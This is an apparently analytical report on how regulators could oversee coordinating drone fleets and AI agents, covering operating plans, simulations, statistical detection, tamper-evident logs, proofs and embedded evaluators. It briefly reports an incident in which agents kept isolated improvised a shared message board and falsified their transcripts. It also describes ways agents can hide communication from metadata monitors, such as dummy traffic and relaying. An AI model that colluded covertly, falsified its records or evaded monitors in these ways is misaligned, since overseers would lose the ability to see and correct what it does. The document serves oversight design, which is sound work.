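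Applicants for either authorisation must also submit their company manual and their procedures for keeping records and reporting incidents, according to the FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025). Only applicants for a certificate must add a training programme, assessments of communication and ground risks, and a safety management system.

The proposal would let a package-delivery firm fly up to 100 active drones under a permit, so both firms in the town would qualify for the lighter process. Ten firms with 100 drones each would also qualify, although their combined fleet of 1,000 could go wrong in far more ways than any single firm's fleet. Because the limit applies to each operator separately, the FAA would have to rely on traffic services and area approvals to deal with the combined fleet.

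The FAA would approve data service providers in two stages. It would first certify the organisation, after examining areas such as its training, quality management and handling of changes. It would then authorise each service separately. The provider would have to prove that the service meets its performance requirements, works with other services and authenticates its messages so that a sender cannot later deny them. An operator could act as its own provider, which would save money but leave the firm checking its own plans.

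The FAA already asks some providers to report monthly on whether the drones' control links met the contract's targets for availability, delay, continuity and integrity (*Automated Data Service Provider (ADSP) Monthly Report User Guide*, 2025). These figures show whether commands reached the drones reliably, but a provider could meet every target and still miss overlaps between plans. A test with deliberately conflicting plans would better show whether the provider catches them.

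The proposal requires plan-sharing only for some flights. According to TTP's *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, a technology consultancy's first reading of the text, it requires strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring for flights in controlled airspace and over more densely populated areas. A busy drone route over farmland might not be covered.

The final rule may differ. The FAA sent it to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, as Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline reported by AVweb.

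The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) describes how such rules develop. The agency first judged complex drone operations individually. The conditions it imposed became more uniform over time, which it treats as a sign that it should write a general rule. Overseers of software agents could also start by judging operations individually, because they don't yet have enough experience to write good general conditions.

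### Results from Dallas

The most useful US test of shared plans is taking place around Dallas and Fort Worth. CANSO's *Wing Simulating Sharing the Dallas Skies* describes how seven operators simulated a realistic day of commercial traffic before live flights began. The first live flights in shared airspace were on 25 June 2024, according to Butterworth-Hayes's *One year on*. Operators signed letters of intent to share data, and the FAA limited the evaluation to uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet above ground.

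Two rival drone delivery companies, Wing and Flytrex, later began daily flights over the same communities. Their systems share planned flights and adjust routes automatically, according to the companies' announcement on Business Wire. DroneLife (2026), citing Flytrex, reported that the wider programme had 17 operators and service providers by January 2026. By June 2026, the system was handling thousands of flights a month without an airspace conflict, according to the companies' figures in Unmanned Airspace.

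These results show that competitors can share plans routinely, which nobody had shown before in American commercial service. They are weaker evidence of safety, because the figures come from the companies and the published accounts do not define "conflict". If it means an overlap between two accepted plans, the system should produce none by design, and the more useful figure is how often drones left their plans.

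Even if "conflict" means a dangerous approach, the number of flights matters. As a rule of thumb, after n flights without a dangerous approach, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). If the companies had made 50,000 flights, the rate could be as high as one in about 17,000. At that rate, if the town's 40 drones each made 20 flights a day, there would be a dangerous approach about every three weeks.

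### Testing the program instead of the plan

Trading firms could not publish their plans as the drone operators do, because anyone who knew a firm was about to buy a share could buy it first and sell it to the firm at a higher price. EU law instead requires the firms to test their programs. The detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which supplements the financial markets directive MiFID II.

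Before deploying or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market to check that it does not behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm also checks that the algorithm exchanges data correctly with the venue's systems. A person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. Once a year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

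Once a trading algorithm goes live, the firm must keep it within preset limits on the financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the venues it uses. These limits resemble an operating plan, although the firm holds them itself instead of filing them before each day's trading. Regulators do not approve the algorithm in advance, but they can require a firm to describe its strategies and limits.

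The drone authority could likewise have each firm test its routing software. A test can include situations that no single flight plan covers, such as the loss of satellite signals across the town. But the authority would have to trust that the test represents real conditions, whereas it can check compliance with a flight plan from the drones' positions alone.

Trading venues must provide test facilities, but RTS 6 does not require rival firms to test their algorithms together. This gap matters for groups of agents because two algorithms can each pass their own tests and still drive a price down by reacting to each other's sales.

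### Satellites share plans with no common approver

Satellites are an example of what operators can achieve by sharing plans voluntarily. National regulators license satellites, but no international body approves their trajectories or can order operators in different countries to change them.

SpaceX publishes the predicted trajectories of its Starlink satellites. The satellites use tracking data to plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres automatically. The company reported 144,404 such manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission for the six months to May 2025, or almost 800 a day. In 2021, SpaceX agreed with NASA that if a Starlink satellite and a NASA spacecraft were going to pass too close to each other, the Starlink satellite would move and the NASA spacecraft would stay on course.

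Such agreements cover only the operators that make them. In December 2025, Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, reported that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. He said that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with satellites already in orbit. CAS Space, the launch company, replied that it chose its launch times to avoid known objects, and that the close approach occurred nearly 48 hours after the rocket released its satellites.

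Both statements could be true. The launch company considered its responsibility over soon after release, and no common approver had required anyone to file a plan for the following days. An overseer can prevent such a gap by refusing to let one operator's plan end until another operator has accepted responsibility for the next part.

SpaceX has described another close approach, in late 2025, between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator did not share its plans. The two were due to pass about 9 kilometres apart, but five hours beforehand the other satellite manoeuvred and cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite still had time to move away. Two drones closing at 30 metres per second have only seconds to respond to an unexpected manoeuvre, so the town has a much stronger case for a common approver.

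### What a plan for software agents should contain

A drone operator can file a route before the flight, but an agent built on a language model decides many of its steps as it goes, so its plan would have to limit its actions instead of listing them. Drone plans already work this way to some extent, since a plan that specifies a volume of airspace lets the drone choose its exact path within it.

Suppose each firm in the town also uses software agents to book landing pads and charging time. The firm's plan might contain the following.

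| Part of the plan | Example | What the overseer can check without reading messages |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Make, swap and cancel bookings, but change no flight software | Requests reaching the booking and flight systems |
| Resources | $2,000 a day and 10 requests a second | Totals at the payment service and the booking system |
| Counterparties | The two pad owners and the other firm's booking agents | Recipients of payments and network connections |
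| Population | No more than 12 agents at once, including helpers they create | Number of active identities the firm has registered |
| Fallback state | Make no new bookings, and keep existing ones for 30 minutes | Whether new bookings stop |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Three breaches in a day, or any unregistered helper | The count of breaches, and actions under unknown identities |

The limit on the number of agents is easy to overlook. As with spending caps, it has to include any helpers the agents create. Otherwise, a firm could get approval for 12 agents and let them create hundreds more.

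A booking service could compare these plans much as the drone services compare volumes. It would add up the requests each firm may send and check the total against its own capacity. It would look for agents with permission to change the same record, and make one wait until the other finishes. It would also check the fallback states, because if two firms plan to telephone the same pad owner when their agents fail, simultaneous failures may overwhelm that person.

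Such a plan might have helped in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The agents were meant to work in isolation, so the plan would have listed no other agents as counterparties, and the first message on the improvised board would have breached it, whatever the message meant. Someone would still have had to check what agents wrote to the software service. Conditions for withdrawal might have mattered more, because they would have required the staff who let the test continue in June either to stop it or to justify an exception to someone else.

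### Which rules already ask for any of this

RTS 6 covers much of the list for trading agents, including any built on language models. A firm must set limits on what, how much and where its algorithm trades, and must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders. The regulation does not limit how many agents a firm may run at once or require an outsider to compare one firm's limits with another's.

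The EU's AI Act requires less specific information about a wider range of systems. Providers of systems it classifies as high-risk must document each system's intended purpose, human oversight measures and interactions with other software, including other AI systems. Some organisations that use these systems must also describe how long and how often they intend to use them. But these duties apply to individual systems, and many groups of software agents will not count as high-risk.

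Recent voluntary proposals come closer to an operating plan. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict the tools and data agents can use, give agents identities and decide in advance which actions need human approval. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer sign a mandate that limits what a shopping agent may buy and how much it may spend. A merchant can then check a purchase against the mandate without knowing how the agent reached its decision.

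These measures cover permitted actions and resources better than they cover agent population, shared fallback states or comparisons between different operators' plans. An infrastructure owner can make a complete plan a condition of access to its service without waiting for legislation.

### When separately safe plans are unsafe together

The main objection to approving plans is that a group can fail even when each member's plan is sound. If two firms each fly 20 drones, there are 780 possible pairs of drones, and 400 of them contain one drone from each firm. Neither firm can test those 400 pairs properly by itself, so approving each firm's plan separately would leave out more than half of the pairs.

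Comparing plans answers much of this objection as far as collisions are concerned. If no two volumes overlap at the same time and every drone stays inside its own, no two drones can collide, however many there are. This works only if each plan includes everything the drone might do. In the earlier example of poor satellite reception, the conflict would have been visible before take-off if the second fleet's volume had included its climb over slow traffic. But reserving space for every possible reaction would leave much of the sky empty on ordinary days.

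Comparing plans in pairs is not enough when drones share a limited resource. Suppose all 40 plans name the same emergency landing site, which has room for two drones. Any two plans are compatible, so all 780 comparisons succeed, but a third drone in trouble would have nowhere to land. A failure of satellite positioning could send all 40 there at once. The authority can find this problem by counting how many plans name the site, without examining all 9,880 groups of three. It can then require more sites or decide how many simultaneous emergencies to prepare for.

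Other interactions involve reactions that nobody thought to declare, and joint simulation is the best way to look for these before the drones fly. The firms could give a neutral test centre their software in a form that the centre can run but not read. The centre would fly both fleets through a virtual copy of the town, with lost links, sudden airspace closures and bad weather forecasts. The authority would need to see only the resulting positions. The Dallas simulation shows that competing operators will take part in such an exercise, but it was designed to detect conflicts between plans, which is easier than predicting what happens when drones abandon them.

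A simulation cannot cover every combination. Even if the simulator were perfect and 1,000 simulated days passed without a collision, collisions could still happen on as many as about 1 day in 330, by the rule of thumb used for Dallas. The authority would do better to concentrate on difficult days than to repeat ordinary ones. It should also keep the spacing between drones as protection against whatever the simulation missed. It would have to repeat the tests when either firm changed its software, unless it had approved that kind of change in advance.

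## What an overseer can monitor, and what each option misses

Plans and simulations miss some of the ways two fleets can react to each other, so the authority also has to watch the drones in flight. It already receives their positions and could ask the firms for more information. With each further kind of access, it would learn more about how the drones coordinate, but the firms would have to agree to more, and the information would often arrive later.

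| What the overseer gets | What it can detect | What it misses | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and positions | Drones too close together, departures from plans, joint patterns over time | Whether a pattern comes from messages, shared conditions or chance | Nobody further, if the law already requires position reports |
| Message metadata: who contacted whom, when and how much they sent | New links between fleets, unusual bursts of traffic, a drone that many others contact | What the messages mean, and coordination without messages | The firms or the network that carries the traffic, within the law on communications data |
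| Sealed logs that the operator keeps and opens on request | What agents sent and recorded, and later changes to the record | Whatever the agents did not log or nobody can interpret | Each firm whose records the overseer opens |
| Proofs or signed hardware reports that agents followed a rule | Breaches of an exactly stated rule, unapproved software | Harm that the rule does not mention, activity on other machines | The operator, which has to build the system |
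| Inspectors inside the operator | Problems that nobody thought to write a rule about | Whatever they lack the time or permission to examine | The operator, unless a law compels it |

### Inferring coordination from actions

The authority can check distances and compliance with flight plans by simple arithmetic on the positions. A secret division of the town between the two fleets is harder to detect, because no single flight is evidence of it. To detect it, the authority has to compare what the fleets do together with what they would do if each acted independently.

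*Mutual information* measures the difference. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two choices X and Y, it is:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often x and y occur together, p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall, and the sum covers every combination of x and y. If the choices are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

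Suppose each firm concentrates its flights on the east of the town on half of all mornings and on the west on the other half. If the firms choose independently, they pick opposite sides on about half of all mornings, and the mutual information between their choices is zero. If they always pick opposite sides, the mutual information is one bit, because either firm's choice reveals the other's. If they pick opposite sides on 80 per cent of mornings, the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

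Ten mornings would be too few to show that the firms are not choosing independently. Independent firms would pick opposite sides on at least eight of ten mornings about 5 per cent of the time, but the chance of their doing so on at least 80 of 100 mornings is less than one in a billion.

Even then, the firms may be responding to the same conditions. On windy days, for example, the first firm's drones might be too light to fly on the exposed west side, so the second firm picks up the orders there. The authority can test this explanation by calculating the mutual information separately for windy and calm days. If it falls to nearly zero in both groups, the wind accounts for the pattern. But the authority can only rule out causes it has thought of and recorded.

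Mutual information also doesn't show which agent is following which. *Transfer entropy* measures how much one agent's past improves a prediction of another agent's next move when the second agent's own past is already known. Suppose drone 7 turns left or right at random every second, and drone 22 copies each turn a second later. Their turns at any one moment are unrelated, so the mutual information between them is zero. The transfer entropy is one bit from drone 7 to drone 22 and zero the other way. The authority would know that drone 22 was following, but not whether it had received a message or tracked drone 7 with its camera. If drone 22 copied within a tenth of a second, position reports once a second would not show which drone led.

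Tests that compare agents in pairs can miss coordination among three or more. For example, drones 7 and 22 might each pick a side of the river at random, while drone 31 flies on the north side if they pick the same side and on the south side otherwise. Any two of the three would appear independent, even though the choices of drones 7 and 22 together determine drone 31's.

### An experiment with agents that could not communicate

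Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried measures of this kind on groups of ten language-model agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents then learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and did not know how many others were playing. If all ten lower their guesses by the same amount after hearing "too high", the total drops too far and then swings back, so a group does better when its members respond differently.

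Riedl ran 600 groups on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with 200 under each of three sets of instructions. The first set gave only the rules of the game. The second also gave each agent a personality and a background, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The main test compares the group with the sum of its members:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

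V_t is the group's total error in round t, and X_{k,t} is agent k's guess in that round minus an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. The test can miss coordination among agents that behave alike, because the sum then counts the same information several times, which can make S negative.

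Riedl shuffled the data to find out what uncoordinated agents would produce. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, so no agent kept a consistent role. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which preserved each agent's habits but broke the alignment between agents. An overseer could do the same with flight records, for example by pairing one firm's flights on one Monday with the other firm's flights on another.

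Only about 3.5 per cent of the individual groups passed the main test at the usual 5 per cent threshold, no more than chance would produce. But when Riedl combined the results of all the groups, they gave strong evidence of coordination, with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁶ of arising by chance. A second test, which measured how well the current state of a pair of agents predicted the pair's joint future, also found coordination under all three sets of instructions.

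Sets of three agents typically carried significant information about the group's next error only in groups where one hidden sentence told the agents to think about others. The three kinds of group solved the game about equally often, so an overseer who recorded only their success would have missed the instruction's effect on how the agents behaved.

Three other large models, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, gave similar results, while a small Meta model mostly failed to coordinate. These results all come from a single game, and Riedl cautions that such measures are hard to estimate from short records. The contrast between single groups and the combined result matters most for the drone authority. It may be able to use such statistics to detect, over several months, that two fleets are coordinating, but they are a poor basis for deciding this afternoon that two particular drones are. The authority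 also cannot use them to tell whether the fleets have agreed to keep apart or to divide up customers.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the agents in the town have 10,000 interactions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor detects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 9 dangerous interactions and about 100 harmless ones, so only one in twelve of the alarms the authority receives each day is real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the work will occupy seven people full time, and they may start to dismiss alarms without looking closely.

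In general, the share of alarms that are real is:

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of interactions that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When danger is rare, f matters far more than d. In the example, perfect detection would add one real alarm a day, while cutting f to 0.1 per cent would remove about 90 false ones.

A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate, with unrelated errors, and checked the 109 flagged interactions, about eight real alarms and one false one would remain. However, the two monitors together would miss two dangerous interactions a day instead of one. Two programs that analyse the same position reports will probably fail on the same cases, so the second should use different evidence, such as message metadata or the firms' logs. The need for different evidence is the best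 practical reason for an overseer to seek more than one kind of access.

Running many statistical tests produces many false alarms. If the authority tested all 780 pairs of drones for coordination at the 5 per cent threshold, it would flag about 39 pairs even if every drone acted independently. The number of interactions to monitor is also likely to grow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that interactions between agents could come to outnumber all those involving people, while existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

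### Message metadata

An authority can still learn something from the timing and size of encrypted messages. Suppose two drones from different firms normally exchange a few hundred bytes when they meet. If one morning the two fleets exchange 50 kilobytes before any drone has taken off, the authority cannot tell what they said, but it can ask about that specific exchange and compare the day's flights with those of other days. A change in the usual size or timing of messages may also be an early sign that the agents have changed their coordination protocol.

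Metadata is most useful where agents should not be communicating at all, as in OpenAI's July 2026 test. It is less useful for the two drone fleets, which have good reasons to communicate constantly.

Monitoring message traffic is also easy to defeat. Agents can send dummy messages at regular intervals to hide a burst of real ones, pass messages through a third machine to hide the recipient, or use a service the overseer doesn't record. An absence of traffic is also weak evidence that agents aren't coordinating, since Riedl's agents coordinated without sending each other anything.

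### Logs that the operator cannot quietly rewrite

An operator can keep its agents' messages private and still make them available as evidence. Usually, the logging software chains the entries together by computing a short code, or hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every hash after it. If the operator sends the authority the latest hash once a minute, the authority stores less than 50 kilobytes a day and learns nothing about the contents. After an accident, the authority asks for the log, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the hashes it holds.

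If the software arranges the hashes as a tree, the firm can show that a single entry belongs to a log of a million without revealing the rest of the log. It only has to supply about 20 other hashes, which reveal nothing readable. The authority could therefore ask for the records of the 109 interactions that its monitor flagged without seeing the other 9,891.

A seal protects a log entry only after it is written and does not correct a false one. An agent that can write to its own log may falsify an entry before it is sealed, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts in July. The logging software should therefore run where the agents cannot reach it. The authority can also compare the two firms' logs, because a message that drone 7 sent should also appear in drone 22's record, but this will not reveal a message that both firms omit. An overseer who reads every message may still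 miss a concealed meaning.

### Proving that agents followed a rule

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an operator prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. The operator first gives the authority a hash of its records, which commits the operator to their contents. It then generates a proof that, for example, no agent in those records spent more than its cap. The authority can verify the proof quickly and learns only that the statement is true of the records.

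This approach could help check the rule that one firm's flights must not depend on its rival's private plans. A recording of a single day cannot show whether the firm followed that rule. The firm could commit in advance to a routing program whose only inputs are the firm's orders, the weather and a random number from the authority. Each day it would prove that this program produced its routes from those inputs, and the authority would check the routes against the drones' positions. The rival's plans could then affect the flights only through the inputs, for instance if the firm's sales staff had agreed to turn away customers in the west.

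Generating such a proof takes much more computation than running the program, so the method suits short, exact rules, such as spending totals, better than the workings of a large language model.

*Hardware attestation* lets an overseer check which software an agent's machine has loaded. A protected part of the machine's chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the chip's maker installed. The overseer compares the hash with that of the approved version. This can reveal an unapproved update before the agent starts operating, but the overseer has to trust the chip and its maker. The overseer also learns only which software is running. If that software is a language model that can write any message, the overseer can predict little about what it will send from knowing its version.

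Related techniques already work on a small scale. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test that used *secure computation*, in which parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The computation took just over a minute, which would be fast enough to compare the two firms' plans for the day but too slow for two drones about to meet. MINT Research also reports an arrangement in which Google cannot see an outside evaluator's test questions. Such secrecy also helps an overseer, because an operator cannot train its agents to pass questions it has never seen.

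### Inspectors inside the company

All the options so far require the overseer to know what to look for. An inspector who works within an operator's organization can follow up on anything unexpected, question the staff and find out why an agent behaved as it did. AI developers have recently begun to try this.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work within a company, and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also host them and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

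According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, but as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

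Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like that of its employees. The team's six members have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may publicly dispute the removals without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

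An earlier METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded team, shows how much such terms matter. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access could hardly have made that judgment. But METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

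OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
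| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

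This is less than Altman promised. Assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system and can speak freely only to staff the company has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. That right is valuable because readers who know what the assessors could not examine are less likely to assume that no problems exist there. thezvi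 points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is a larger omission.

As announced, none of the four assessments is mainly about how agents coordinate. METR's comes closest, since the notes that led to the July message board first appeared in training. Better access would not entirely solve the problem. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from one model to a group of agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, said afterwards that the field lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing together (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

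An inspector at one of the two drone firms would also see only one side of each exchange between the fleets. Reuters reports that AI companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, to keep secrets from leaking. Such a ban would stop a single inspector from seeing both sides of an exchange between rivals' agents. The authority would therefore need separate inspectors at each firm who report to it and not to each other.

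### Watching interactions instead of agents

Most of these inspections still examine one company or one model at a time. *Coordination transparency*, a proposal published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2026, focuses instead on the exchanges between agents. It argues that existing rules were made for human decisions and fail when the outcome comes from machines coordinating with each other. For example, an operator with a screen and a stop button for every drone has no real control if the drones settle everything between themselves before anyone can press a button. On this view, a better screen would not solve the problem, because no single drone makes the decision the operator wants to control.

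The proposal has four parts: logs of interactions, live monitoring of coordination, "hooks" through which people can intervene, and boundaries that the agents may not cross. In the town, the log would record each meeting between two drones, including which one gave way. Live monitoring would track how often the fleets' movements depended on each other. A hook might be a command that makes the landing-pad system refuse new bookings, and one boundary would be a minimum distance.

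The German petrol stations are the clearest case for this approach, because auditing only one station would have missed an effect that appeared only when both rivals used pricing software. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* warns that current risk frameworks are not equipped for interactions between different operators' systems.

An outside overseer can adopt only part of the proposal by itself. The drone authority can set boundaries and use the position data it has to monitor joint movements, but the firms would have to supply the logs and build the hooks. The authority would also need staff who can interpret the results, and regulators' expertise in multi-agent systems is often limited, according to OwnYourAI, an AI vendor that has summarised the article. There is also no agreement on what to disclose. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), a study of early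 adopters who build groups of language-model agents, finds that transparency remains poorly defined for such systems.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Firms have good reason to keep some of this information from competitors, and an inspector may later work for one. According to Reuters, an evaluator may need the information a company regards as its most valuable secret to judge a risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals from METR's report. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

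That is a reason not to publish the information, but not a reason to withhold it from an overseer who must keep it confidential. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiner. Anthropic also pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

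An overseer can also ask for less information, such as a proof that a spending cap held instead of the accounts, or logs only for flagged interactions. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that a secure AI system could act as an intermediary, receiving sensitive information from several parties without disclosing it more widely. Such a system could read both drone firms' messages and report only whether they had discussed dividing the town. The firms and the authority would all have to trust it. The AI agents that read the July transcripts made mistakes, which is a reason to have people check a sample of the system's answers.

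Customers' privacy is a concern even if the overseer receives only the drones' positions. A drone's track ends at somebody's house, and a year of tracks would show who gets regular deliveries from a pharmacy. Deleting the tracks after a few days would protect customers but destroy the long record that the authority needs to detect whether firms are dividing the market. The authority could instead keep a daily count of each firm's flights to the east and the west, and delete the addresses. Those counts would be enough to calculate the mutual information between the firms' choices. The authority would need to keep full tracks only for near misses and for flights under investigation.

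## When agents change their coordination faster than anyone can review it

What an overseer learns from a test, a log or an inspection applies to how the agents coordinated at the time. Suppose the drones in the town revise their coordination protocol every six hours, and a specialist needs five days to review one version. The drones make 20 revisions during each review, so the specialist's verdict applies to a version they no longer use. After 30 days, the drones have made 120 revisions and the specialist has reviewed six versions.

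Hiring more specialists helps only if together they can review faster than the drones revise. If the drones make four revisions a day and each takes one specialist five days to review, 20 specialists would be fully occupied, and one day's illness would leave a backlog they could never clear. Twenty-five specialists could clear it, but each verdict would still arrive five days after the revision, because adding reviewers doesn't make any single review faster. The authority would have to let the drones use unreviewed versions or make them wait five days for each new one.

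The two firms may also revise their software separately. If each does so every six hours, at different times, the combination changes eight times a day, and the authority needs more than 40 specialists to review every combination.

### Engineers, retraining and the agents themselves

Engineers change a protocol by editing its code. The edit has a date, a list of altered lines and a person who can explain it, and the firm can delay the change until the authority approves it.

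Retraining a model on new data is harder to review because it changes millions of the model's numbers, and nobody can read those changes. A reviewer has to compare how the old and new versions behave in tests. The firm still decides when to install the new version.

Agents can also change how they coordinate while running, without any change to the installed software, as OpenAI's agents did within days in July 2026. The firm then has no new release to hold back, and checking the software version does not reveal the change.

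### Limits that hold under any protocol

The authority does not need to review a change that cannot affect its limits. The 214-metre separation depends on how fast the drones approach, how quickly they respond and move aside, and which way they turn, but not on how they decide which goes first. The firms can therefore rewrite that part of the protocol every six hours without affecting the calculation. Similarly, a spending cap at a payment service holds no matter how the agents bargain.

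But a revision might change a property that the calculation depends on. If new software raised each drone's top speed from 15 to 20 metres per second, the required separation would grow from 214 to 279 metres. If one firm's drones began to dodge left, no separation would be enough. The authority should therefore freeze these properties and let the firms change the rest. It can measure speed every day from the position reports. It can observe response times only in the rare encounters where drones have to respond, so it should test those separately.

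The town still loses capacity under such limits, and they would not stop a new protocol from dividing the town between the two firms.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A regulator can approve a set of future changes together with the original product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, through a *predetermined change control plan*. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

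In the 2024 edition of the same guidance, the FDA advised manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes in a plan, and to link each one to a test with a pass mark set in advance. It also advised them to state whether software will make any of the changes automatically, and suggested that they limit the range of automatic updates. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan, or skips the plan's tests, will probably need a new authorisation. If it goes ahead without one, the FDA can have the device seized or seek a court order.

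*Fibresolve*, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease, has been through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to reach the accuracy targets set for the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Fixed targets matter most when changes are frequent. If each revision of the drones' protocol only had to perform within 1 per cent of the one before, four revisions a day could cut its performance by 70 per cent in a month without failing a test.

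The EU's AI Act similarly requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider might try to rely on a phrase as broad as "improvements to coordination", which would exempt almost any change.

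Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 2021, vehicle regulators approve the manufacturer's system for managing software updates as well as the vehicle. Manufacturers use an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a particular approval. The testing company UL explains that the identifier for steering, which falls under Regulation 79, would begin with "RX79", and inspectors can read it from the vehicle. The software company itemis adds that the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions each identifier covers, and must assess whether each update affects the approval. If an update fails, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous version.

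This arrangement can handle frequent updates because the regulator does not examine each one. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update matters, and it has a commercial reason to decide that the update does not. A drone authority that copied the system would need to check a sample of those judgements.

The authority's plan for the two firms might look like this.

| Change to the drones' software | When the firm may introduce it |
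|---|---|
| Wording or format of messages | At once, after filing the new format |
| Which drone uses a landing pad or corridor first | After passing a fixed set of simulated days with the other firm's current software |
| How early a drone starts to avoid another | After the same simulation, and never later than the distance in the approved plan |
| Top speed, response time or direction of turn | Only with a new approval |

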